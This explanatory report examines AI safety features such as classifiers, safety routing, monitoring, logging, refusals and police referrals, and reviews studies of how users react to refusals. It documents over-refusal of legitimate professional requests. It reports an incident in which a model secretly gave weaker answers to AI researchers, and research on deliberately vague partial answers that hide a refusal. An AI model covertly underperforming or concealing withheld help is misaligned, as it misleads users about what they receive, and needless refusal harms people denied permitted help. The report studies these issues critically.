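# When Safety Features Make Users See an AI Model as Working Against Them

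## How safety features reach the user

A safety feature is any measure an AI provider adds to limit harm. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have many. The model may decline a request, or the service may pass a message to a more cautious model than the one the user picked (safety routing). Software and staff check conversations for danger or rule-breaking (monitoring), and the company stores conversations after they end (logging). Some services also add a watermark to the model's output, a hidden signal that lets a detector recognise it as AI-generated. In rare cases, a company reports a user to the police.

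Providers describe these features as protection, but many users think the features are directed against them. They complain that the model suspects them, that the company spies on them, or that the product got worse after they paid for it. How accurate these complaints are depends on the feature, and users can't see much of how the features work.

### The path of one message

A nurse might ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. Nurses have good reason to know, but a person thinking of suicide, or of poisoning someone, might use the same words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, discusses nearly the same case, in which a user asking about overdoses says she is a nurse but cannot prove it. The steps below combine what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their services, and any one service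 may not have all of them or follow this order.

A safety classifier is a separate program that scores messages or replies for signs of misuse or danger, and it usually checks the question early. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers on the Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 models check every request along with everything else the model reads, including stored memory, search results and attached files. A pharmacology paper that the nurse uploaded earlier could therefore trigger a classifier that her question alone would not.

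Users don't see a safety classifier's screening unless it gives their exchange a high score. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. First, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Suspicious exchanges then go to a stronger classifier that needs more compute. The probe's many false positives (harmless messages marked as harmful) are acceptable because a flag only sends the exchange to the second classifier. Anthropic's first version of these classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The later design refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, over a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

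That average is a poor guide to how often a toxicologist will encounter errors. Most traffic is nowhere near a forbidden subject, so the errors probably fall on the minority whose work is close to one. Anthropic advises professional biologists against using its more capable Fable 5 and 5.1 models for research, since their filters catch a large fraction of biology queries that have both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes these filters as "intentionally broad". Whether such a block counts as a false positive depends partly on the definition, because the classifier worked as Anthropic intended but blocked a harmless biologist.

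A high score may lead to a change of model. Dual-use toxicology questions go from Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 still answers everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. A question about lethal doses falls between these categories, and the nurse cannot know in advance which model will answer it. If the model changes, she sees a notice and a label showing which model answered, and Opus 5 stays selected until she changes back. She can also turn off automatic switching, but then a flagged message pauses the conversation. She cannot see the score or the "account trust signals" that Anthropic is adding to its safeguards and has not listed. Anthropic charges for requests that a biology classifier stops before any output, including those from an honest nurse. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

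OpenAI describes an extra automated check on some biological and cybersecurity requests to its GPT-5.6 models. The user sees a notice that the request "requires additional safety checks" and may get the option to use a faster, weaker model. OpenAI adds that the notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. After a series of risky-looking requests, the check can apply to every request from that account for a time, whatever the subject. Routing in ChatGPT has been less conspicuous. When OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to a different model in October 2025, it said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*.

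If the question reaches a model, the model's training affects whether it answers. A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, and an over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. Askell and Carlsmith think the nurse should get her answer, with appropriate care, unless something in the context makes her claim implausible. The context includes instructions from the operator, the business that built the app, which the user usually cannot read. If the operator says the assistant works with intensive-care teams, the model should be more willing to answer. If the operator warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable, it should probably decline. A shop's customer-service bot should hesitate and suggest better resources. The same nurse can therefore ask the same model the same question in several apps and get different treatment without seeing why.

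Partial compliance falls between answering and refusing. The model gives general information but leaves out the details that someone could misuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a deliberately vague or incomplete reply with no explicit statement of refusal, and describes an "illusion of compliance". The nurse might not realise that anything is missing. Askell and Carlsmith, by contrast, say the model should make plain that it is not helping in full, though it need not give its reasons.

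A classifier may check the reply too, as the model writes it. Anthropic's newer one evaluates the reply together with the question, because an answer that looks harmless on its own can be harmful in light of what the user asked. If the classifier blocks the reply, the text may stop partway. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then sees the message "This content can't be shown". People who use another company's app may be told less. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the developer's program receives an error code, and the developer decides what to tell the customer. If the developer has not given each customer a separate identifier, OpenAI may respond to suspicious traffic by suspending the whole organisation's access to the model, so one customer can lose the service because of another's messages.

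The provider then stores the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat deleted from a consumer account disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days. If an automated classifier has flagged the chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

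A flag can also lead to human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. OpenAI has a good reason for using human reviewers, since automated systems detect signals but do not fully capture intent. Reviewers would probably dismiss the nurse's case, but a stranger would still have read her conversation, and OpenAI does not commit to telling users when it dismisses their cases.

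The consequences of a finding of violation are easier to see. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists warnings, blocked replies, a bar on sharing the chat and, for egregious behaviour, a ban. Whether the user will be told the reasons is less certain. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it "may" notify the user with details, and it offers an appeal. One recruiter of security specialists wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, that he had lost his account for pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT, and that a form letter had rejected his appeal. Nobody has verified his story, but a user who receives a form letter cannot tell whether anyone read the appeal.

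The last possible step is a police referral, in which the provider itself decides to pass a conversation to law enforcement. OpenAI reserves referrals for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described one case in a letter to a Canadian minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. After human reviewers examined the account, OpenAI banned it but judged that it did not meet the threshold for telling the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer that account under its revised criteria.

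### Whom a safety feature protects

Some features protect the user, such as a crisis line offered to someone in distress or a warning about dosage. Others protect other people, such as weapons classifiers and police referrals. A third group protects the company. Askell and Carlsmith list reputational, legal, political and financial harm to Anthropic among the costs they want the model to weigh, and Anthropic's classifiers also block distillation, the extraction of a model's abilities to train a rival.

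Only a feature that protects the user can honestly be presented as on the user's side. A biologist may agree that the world needs weapons filters, as an airline passenger may agree with baggage screening, but the filters mainly benefit others, while she loses time and answers. Telling her that the filters are for her own safety would be false, and she knows enough to notice. Even a feature that protects the user may go against what the user wants at that moment.

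One safety feature often serves several purposes. A refusal to discuss lethal doses might protect a suicidal user, a potential victim of poisoning or the provider's reputation, and a nurse who receives it cannot tell which purpose the provider had in mind. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) combine these purposes in a single clause, which reserves the right to withhold access to protect "our service or users or anyone else". A user who suspects that the company is protecting itself has little evidence to the contrary.

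### What users believe when they complain

Users who complain tend to mix three beliefs: that the model distrusts them, that the company is watching them, and that someone changed the product without telling them. These beliefs have different causes and need different remedies.

Users come to believe that a model distrusts them mostly because of refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of the ways in which models decline, treats a refusal as an act of communication as well as a safety measure, and in conversation a refusal can easily sound like a judgement of the user's character. Askell and Carlsmith tell the model to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. On this view, a refusal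 is a policy towards everyone who might send that message, so the sender has no reason to take it personally. This reasoning holds for a model that knows nothing about the sender. It weakens once a service adds account trust signals, or extra checks based on an account's recent history, because the treatment then depends on who is asking.

Users who believe the company is watching are, in a literal sense, right. Software scores every request on the Claude models described above, although reviewers see only a small part of the traffic. A gentler refusal does not address this belief, which depends on what the company keeps, who can read it and where it might go.

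The belief that someone secretly changed the product was correct for users whose answers Claude Fable 5 deliberately weakened in June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, its safety documentation, disclosed the restriction. When a request concerned the development of frontier AI models, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers were furious within hours, and Nathan Lambert wrote that he had had his access "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted the company's reason for the secrecy: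 attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one takes longer to make robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests.

Users are also right to believe that police referrals work against them. When a company hands a user's conversation to the police, it deliberately acts against that user's wishes, whatever good the referral does. Some of the hostility toward safety features therefore comes from an accurate belief, which better explanations cannot change.

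### What three theories predict

Psychologists and lawyers studied reactions to restriction and surveillance long before chatbots. In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, which holds that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom want to restore it and find the forbidden option more attractive. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when they believed more firmly that they had it. A service that stops answering questions it answered last month should therefore meet more resistance than one that never answered them. Users might resist by trying to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to answer what its makers trained it to refuse, or by switching to an unrestricted model, which refuses little or nothing.

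Research on procedural justice is more encouraging for providers. Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he argued that people defer to an authority largely because they think it treats them fairly, even when it decides against them. Fair treatment here means a chance to be heard, consistent rules, respect and honest motives.

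The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free-speech law, where judges worried that vague rules and surveillance would deter people from lawful as well as unlawful speech. Applied to chatbots, it predicts that users will stop telling the model true things about themselves or their purposes.

| Theory | Refusals | Monitoring | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Users want the answer more, and rephrase, jailbreak or leave | Users resent it and look for ways around it | Help if they leave the user a choice, backfire if they lecture |
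| Procedural justice | Users accept a "no" that seems consistent, respectful and open to appeal | Users tolerate it under known rules, evenly applied | Help even when the answer stays "no" |
| Chilling effect | Users drop nearby lawful subjects if they fear a mark against them | Harmless users also say less and hide their purposes | May deepen the silence by reminding users that someone is watching |

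The theories disagree most sharply about whether explaining monitoring to users helps. If Tyler is right, a provider gains acceptance by explaining what it scans and when it calls the police. On the chilling account, the same explanation could make a frightened person leave the conversation. The theories also differ in how easily their effects can be observed, since a company's logs can show jailbreaks but not the questions users decided not to ask.

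Experiments are the best way to separate causes. Zheng and colleagues assigned motives to 480 participants, such as collecting old jokes for a coffee-table book or finding jokes to turn against a group, and showed them replies generated in advance. Controlling both motive and reply let the researchers separate their effects. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) likewise varied explanations and the frequency of refusals separately. In an exploratory analysis, only explanations were associated with a less negative view of refusal across all participants. But experimental situations are artificial. Nobody in the joke study needed the jokes, and a nurse treating a patient may react quite differently.

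Platform histories record what people did when something was at stake, but many things change at once. Willison welcomed Anthropic's move to visible safeguards for Fable 5 but would have preferred it to drop this category of refusals entirely, so some of the anger in that revolt, which looks like a reaction to secrecy, was about the restriction itself and would have come anyway. Surveys and interviews record the reasons people give, which logs and experiments don't, but respondents may misremember or guess. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, and only 13 of the users reported having met such a refusal themselves.

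## Experiments on refusals

Across the experiments, people minded a refusal less when it came with something else, such as a reason, a suggestion or part of an answer. The addition that helped most differed between experiments. All of them measured how people rated a reply shortly after reading it, not what people did afterwards.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about things the model was technically unable to do and one about requests that policy restricted. The plainest style was a brief denial with no reason; the others were factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the unexplained denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, but steering users towards something else also gives them some help, so it is hard to know whether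 participants wanted a more polite refusal or more information.

### Five replies to the same question

Zheng and colleagues came closer to separating the two. Each of their 480 participants asked four chatbots two questions each, for a total of 3,840 replies. The chatbots covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. One question in each pair came with a harmless motive and the other with a malicious one. For some participants, the chatbot fully answered the harmless question and refused the malicious one. For the rest, it did the reverse. Every participant saw each kind of refusal once and rated each reply immediately on seven-point scales.

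OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. For each kind of reply, the table shows the template the researchers gave GPT-4o and the average rating calculated from their published regression.

| Reply | Pattern | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | "Sure! Here's one", then a complete answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
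| Partial compliance | "These processes typically involve several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions" | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | "I cannot assist with that because…" | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | "I can't provide specifics on that topic, but I can suggest…" | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that" | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

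On every scale, partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Redirection, which resembles the diverting style that people liked in 2024, did no better here than a refusal with a reason.

Oddly, participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason. They were judging how open the chatbot seemed about its decision on what to disclose. A refusal with a reason states and explains that decision, whereas partial compliance, as the researchers defined it, hides that there was one. Participants had noticed that they were getting less than they asked for, since they scored these replies 1.34 points lower for compliance than full answers, but presumably they did not realise that the vagueness was deliberate.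 Someone who finds out later may feel very differently, as AI researchers did when they learned that Claude Fable 5 was secretly giving them weaker answers.

The questions were also very mild. Participants asked how vaccines work, what a balanced diet is good for and how to make fire without matches. A general answer to "How do vaccines work?" gives many people most of what they want, but a nurse who needs to know the lethal dose of a painkiller gets almost nothing from a paragraph about how toxicity varies with body weight. Partial compliance may therefore lose much of its advantage with the professionals who run into safety features most often.

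Partial answers are not always safe. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biology research prompts. Nine models refused fewer than half of the requests that had both harmless and harmful uses, and gave partial help with at least 10% of them. This help ranged from harmless information on a related subject to a complete synthesis protocol with a disclaimer. Zheng and colleagues screened their replies for harmful content, so their participants rated only safe partial answers.

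### Does the user's intent matter?

Zheng and colleagues also asked participants how ethically appropriate each reply was. The kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings (eta squared = 0.219), while whether the user's intent was harmless or malicious accounted for 0.04% (eta squared = 0.0004). The researchers conclude that what models do shapes what people think models ought to do. They want developers to shift their attention from detecting harmful intent to writing better refusals.

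I would be a mistake to read the second figure as showing that people don't care who gets refused.

 It is an average over full answers and refusals, and opposite effects cancel out in it. Adding up the coefficients from the study's more detailed regression gives a flat refusal about 3.1 out of 7 for appropriateness when the motive was harmless, and about 4.1 when it was malicious. Full answers went slightly the other way, with 6.1 for harmless motives and 5.8 for malicious ones. Participants did mind when the refusal fell on the wrong person, though they minded not getting an answer a good deal more. (Zheng and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same regression, that malicious users take refusals worse. But the motive and the refusal together determine which group a participant was in, so the separate terms of that regression have no clear meaning on their own.)

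The survey question also favored helpful replies, because participants had to consider how well the reply balanced helpfulness against possible harm. An explanation of vaccines does little harm, so they had good reason to approve of a full answer whatever the user's motive.

### Training models to give partial answers

Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred partial compliance to other refusals, then checked how often models use it. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on 45 questions that look harmless and 440 that look harmful but can have an innocent explanation. The models adapted their replies when the researchers supplied a motive. When the motive was malicious, they used partial compliance less than any other kind of refusal.

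Reward models, the programs whose scores steer a model's replies during training, may be part of the cause. The researchers tested five of them, plus GPT-4o acting as a judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals, while several of the six scored flat refusals highest when the motive was malicious. Training on such scores pushes a model away from the refusals that users rate highest. The scores also conflicted, with two of the six favouring full compliance on the harmful-looking questions regardless of motive.

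*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI has since changed what it rewards in training, a method it used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had learned to judge from the prompt whether the user meant harm, and then to answer in full or refuse. Rewording a request could easily change the outcome. When the researchers asked o3 for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture in two different wordings, it fully answered the more technical request and flatly refused the blunter one.

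Safe-completion training scores the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a severe breach of the safety policy to 1 for a reply that fully complies with it. Another, *h*, runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, because *s* is 0. A flat refusal gets little because *h* is low. With a risky question, the model does best by giving whatever help is safe. Clear reasons for refusing and useful alternatives also raise the helpfulness score. GPT-5, for example, declined to give the pyrotechnic specifications, explained that they could enable harm, and offered to draft a checklist of what to ask the manufacturer.

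Unlike the partial compliance in the 2025 experiment, that reply lets the user see that something is missing. Zheng and colleagues did not test its combination of a reason, a redirection and some general information. Their ratings don't show whether partial answers stay popular once the model admits that they are partial.

OpenAI had reviewers compare answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour. They found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%. Because GPT-5 is a stronger model in general, a second comparison, between two models that differed only in their safety training, is more informative. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of those comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and rated 90% of its replies safe, against 87% for the other model. But the reviewers were judging answers to other people's questions, and Yuan and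 colleagues report no data on whether the people who typed the prompts trusted ChatGPT more or rephrased less. The automated grades are even weaker evidence, since the grading rubric gives a flat refusal the lowest helpfulness score by definition.

Other developers of safety methods have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, keeps the refusal but steers the rest of the reply towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

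### Refusals for lack of knowledge

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar and colleagues tested whether giving a reason for every refusal helps when refusals are frequent. Their 599 American participants each saw replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Of the replies that weren't refusals, half were true and half were false answers that the researchers had produced on purpose. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw 2, and another two saw 4. In each pair, only one group was given reasons for the refusals.

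With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale of 1 to 5, which is still a poor score. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

The frequency of refusals may not be the whole explanation. The system gave only two stock reasons, that it had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. People who saw 2 refusals read each reason once, and people who saw 4 read each one twice. Perhaps a reason stops working when refusals become frequent, or when it is obviously boilerplate. Either would be a problem for a provider that shows a biologist the same notice several times a day.

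The participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. On average, they rated answers of both sorts nearly two points above refusals, but true answers only about 0.75 points above false ones. The accuracy ratings work out at roughly 3.9 out of 5 for true answers and 3.1 for false ones. The typical participant therefore thought false answers were moderately accurate, so the preference doesn't show that people knowingly chose falsehoods. It is still a problem for developers who train models on human ratings, because a model that guesses will score better than one that says it doesn't know.

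Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions made a system's other answers more believable, in the way that a doctor who sometimes admits ignorance can seem more reliable the rest of the time. Participants gave the answers similar accuracy ratings whether or not the system ever refused. Refusals also did not lower the system's overall rating, which averaged 13 items on qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and usefulness. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did.

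All these refusals expressed a lack of knowledge, which limits what they can show about safety features. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" is an admission about the system, and users wouldn't take it as a comment on themselves. A safety refusal implies that the model could answer but won't, and sometimes that the user might be dangerous. Overall ratings may therefore not stay steady when the refusals are about safety. The credibility finding is also hard to apply to safety refusals, because a model's refusal to discuss poisons gives no evidence of how careful it is with facts. I expect the fading of explanations to carry over best, because users would be less receptive from the start to a reason that casts suspicion on them, but no result here establishes this.

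The spacing of the refusals was also artificial. They were placed randomly among unrelated questions, whereas safety refusals cluster around a subject. A toxicologist might get four in a row while asking about the day's work.

### Wordings that accuse

Giving a reason for a refusal can make it worse if the reason amounts to a reproach. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* sorts refusals by the reason the model gives, drawing on research into how people turn each other down. Someone who says no can attribute the refusal to their own inability, an outside rule or the person who asked. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals. The table gives their figures alongside example refusals, invented for this report, to the nurse's question about painkillers.

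| Reason | Example | Where responsibility falls | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Unstated | 23% |
| Inability | "I don't have reliable data on doses." | The model | 1% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't let me give lethal doses." | The provider | 6% |
| Ethics | "Giving out lethal doses would be harmful and wrong." | The request, and so the user | 70% |

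Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%.

The apologies may not have helped much. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to open with an apology and then give moral instruction, typically by advising the user about what is "important" and "not appropriate". A nurse who reads that it is important to use medicines responsibly learns nothing new about medicines, and the reply implies that she needed the reminder.

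Expressions of concern can also come across as accusations. When a prompt asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional to anyone "experiencing thoughts about harming others". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* treats this kind of sympathy as a hidden judgement because it presents the request as a symptom. That seems harsh given the request, but the same sentence would insult a crime novelist. Models also took a disapproving stance in about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm, where the person asking may already feel ashamed.

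These studies describe what models write, and neither tested how users react. The 200 requests were harmful on their face, so the 70% figure can't be applied to requests from nurses and novelists. Complaints provide some evidence of annoyance. OpenAI said it had heard that GPT-5.2 Instant could seem "preachy", and it toned down the moralising preambles in GPT-5.3 Instant. Such complaints don't show how many users felt that way, or whether the change improved their trust.

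*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) offers indirect evidence that users may accept a refusal more readily when it cites a policy ("my guidelines don't allow this") than when it cites ethics ("this would be wrong"). People found AI more acceptable when it checked compliance with moral rules than when it made moral decisions itself, and they were more likely to mention its lack of ulterior motives in the first case. But the participants were observing a scenario, and no AI had refused them anything. A user who hears about a company's guidelines may also suspect the company of protecting itself, and so see an ulterior motive in the refusal.

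### Reactance and procedural justice

The best test of procedural justice in these experiments compares a flat refusal with a refusal that gives a reason, since the user gets no answer either way. In the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected, refusals with a reason scored higher than flat refusals by 0.77 points on satisfaction, 0.91 on ethical appropriateness and 1.53 on transparency, which supports the theory. But partial compliance scored 2.04 points higher than a flat refusal on satisfaction, more than twice the gain from giving a reason.

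A defender of Tyler's theory could fairly object that the experiments left out most of what Tyler meant by a fair process. Participants could not tell the chatbot why they were asking or get a second opinion, and a sentence beginning with "because" is a weak substitute for a chance to be heard. The effect of giving reasons faded, which fits the theory only if repeated stock phrases stop seeming sincere. That is plausible, but Nahar and colleagues did not measure it.

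Reactance has been tested even less. It predicts that refusals will annoy people, and a flat refusal did raise frustration by 2.85 points. But anyone whose question goes unanswered may be frustrated without feeling that someone has taken away a freedom. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) did measure whether people felt their freedom was threatened, using chatbots that gave them feedback on their decisions. Polite wording aroused less anger and less sense of threat, though participants said it bored them. Tone can evidently affect reactance to a chatbot. However, those chatbots commented on people's choices, whereas a refusal takes a choice away.

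The experiments could not test the theory's predictions about jailbreaking or leaving, because they only had people read a fixed reply and fill in a questionnaire. Participants couldn't rephrase the question or try a different model. Brehm expected people to react most strongly when they lose something they are used to having, and the participants had not lost anything like that.

### What a rating cannot show

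Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues spent an average of 15 minutes on it and were paid $12 an hour. They could say they would use the chatbot again without having to do so. All were in the United States, and the researchers could not check whether people stayed in character when playing someone malicious. These limits are ordinary for an experiment on first impressions, but they matter more when the question is whether someone still trusts a service after six months.

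Over months, users may learn things they wouldn't in a single session, such as that an answer they relied on was deliberately vague, or that the same part of their job meets the same refusal every week. It is unclear whether this raises or lowers their trust. In the 2025 experiment, satisfaction was closely associated with how well a reply matched what the participant expected, and expectations change with use. A nurse who learns that a chatbot won't discuss lethal doses might come to accept the limit or might take all her medical questions elsewhere, and in either case she would stop complaining.

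First reactions to refusals could even be too negative. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, users and mental health professionals rated the likely short-term effect of refusals at 3.49 on a seven-point scale and the long-term effect at 4.07, around neutral. These were mostly judgements about written scenarios, so they show what people expect to happen over time rather than what happened.

A provider could settle much of this by randomly assigning its users different styles of refusal and recording over several months who rephrased their requests, complained or left. Outside researchers have to rely on more limited data, such as the votes people cast on live platforms after asking their own questions.

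## User votes when one model refuses and another answers

Researchers who want such votes usually get them from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types a prompt and sees two replies side by side, from unnamed models that the site picks at random. The user votes for one reply, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into public rankings, which AI companies cite when they launch models. Caoui (2025) reports in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that the site had recorded more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025. Arena has since reported more than 5 million monthly users.

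Voters ask their own questions for their own reasons, so a refusal can deny them something they want. That makes a vote closer to real use than a rating from a participant who has to imagine a motive. Arena is less realistic than the experiments in one respect, because the refused user sees another model's answer next to the refusal. On an ordinary service, the user would have to go elsewhere to find out that another model would answer.

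### How often refusals win

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 Arena contests, each with a single prompt and two replies. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier was right 88% of the time on replies it had not seen.

Pasch classifies a refusal as ethical if the model refuses because of safety, law or propriety. A bare "I cannot help with that request" counts as ethical if the user asked how to hack a computer. A refusal is technical if the model lacks the ability or information to answer, as when a model without live data declines to give today's gold price. Disclaimers, in which the model states a concern or admits a limit but still attempts the task, are a separate category.

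| Reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won. Pasch also ran a regression that controlled for the two models, the length of the replies and whether the opponent refused too. In it, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. (A linear regression can produce a drop larger than the average win rate.)

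Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they seem patronising, as if the model had judged the user. That fits the complaints about preachy models, but the votes don't include reasons, and the two kinds of refusal respond to different kinds of requests. If one model says it can't know today's gold price and the other states a price, some voters may suspect that the second model made it up, whereas a voter who wanted a rude joke has no such doubt about the model that told one.

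The votes on disclaimers offer some evidence on a question the experiments did not settle, whether people still like a cautious answer when the model is open about its caution. Ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time against ordinary replies, far more often than ethical refusals did. But Pasch's category includes both partial answers and complete answers preceded by a warning, such as a sentence against gambling followed by a betting formula, so some of these voters got everything they had asked for.

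### When the penalty shrank

Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. The rate was 15% for illegal activity, 5% for sexual and violent content, and 17% for hate, although only 41 prompts were flagged for hate.

Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. But voters may have been no more forgiving, and both models may simply have refused those prompts more often. A refusal has a much better chance against another refusal than against an answer, and two refusals will often tie. The comparison doesn't account for whether the other model also refused, and ties rose from 38% on unflagged prompts to 45% on flagged ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

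Ethical refusals also won slightly more often when they stayed closer to the subject of the prompt, by 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of similarity. For length, the win rate rose 9 points per standard deviation. Pasch appears to have measured that standard deviation across all replies, most of them full answers, so it is probably far more text than a sentence of explanation. Longer refusals also tend to contain more help, since Pasch counted a reply as a refusal even if it went on to suggest alternatives.

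These penalties are large, but they apply to few replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in two large collections of chat logs, and that most negative feedback was about poor answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found that refusal did little to separate the replies people chose from the ones they rejected. Both results are consistent with Pasch, because a refusal usually loses the contest it appears in but most contests don't include one.

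### From a vote to a market share

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to study how refusals affect competition between providers. They estimated a discrete choice model, a standard economic tool that infers how much people value each feature of a product from which product they pick. Theirs covers whether a user sends a safe or a risky prompt and which AI model the user expects to respond best, given that it might refuse.

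Caoui's paper, which also builds a discrete choice model from Arena votes, gives a utility equation that shows how the method works. Utility is a number for how much a user values a reply:

*U*ᵢₚₘ = *β*ᴿᵢ(*p*) · *X*ₚₘ + *β*ᴸᵢ(*p*) · *X*ₘ + *ξ*ₘ + *ε*ᵢₚₘ

- *U*ᵢₚₘ is the utility to user *i* of the reply that model *m* gives to prompt *p*.
- *X*ₚₘ lists measured features of that reply: its formatting, readability and tone.
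- *X*ₘ lists features of the model itself, such as its benchmark scores and how much text it can take in.
- *β*ᴿᵢ(*p*) and *β*ᴸᵢ(*p*) are the weights that user *i* puts on those two sets of features for prompt *p*. A table may be worth a lot in a travel plan and nothing in a poem.
- *ξ*ₘ is any quality of the model that the measured features miss.
- *ε*ᵢₚₘ is a random term for everything else that sways a particular vote.

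The user votes for the reply with the higher utility, or for "both bad" if neither reaches a minimum. Write *V* for the utility without its random term. Among votes that pick a winner, the probability that model A beats model B is then

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ))

The equation can include refusal as one more feature of the reply, equal to 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. Its coefficient is the change in utility from refusing. Pasch's figures allow a rough calculation of this coefficient, as an illustration rather than an estimate from any of these papers. On unflagged prompts, ethical refusals won 7% of contests and lost 55%, which gives a coefficient of ln(7/55), or −2.06. On flagged prompts, they won 11% and lost 43%, which gives −1.36.

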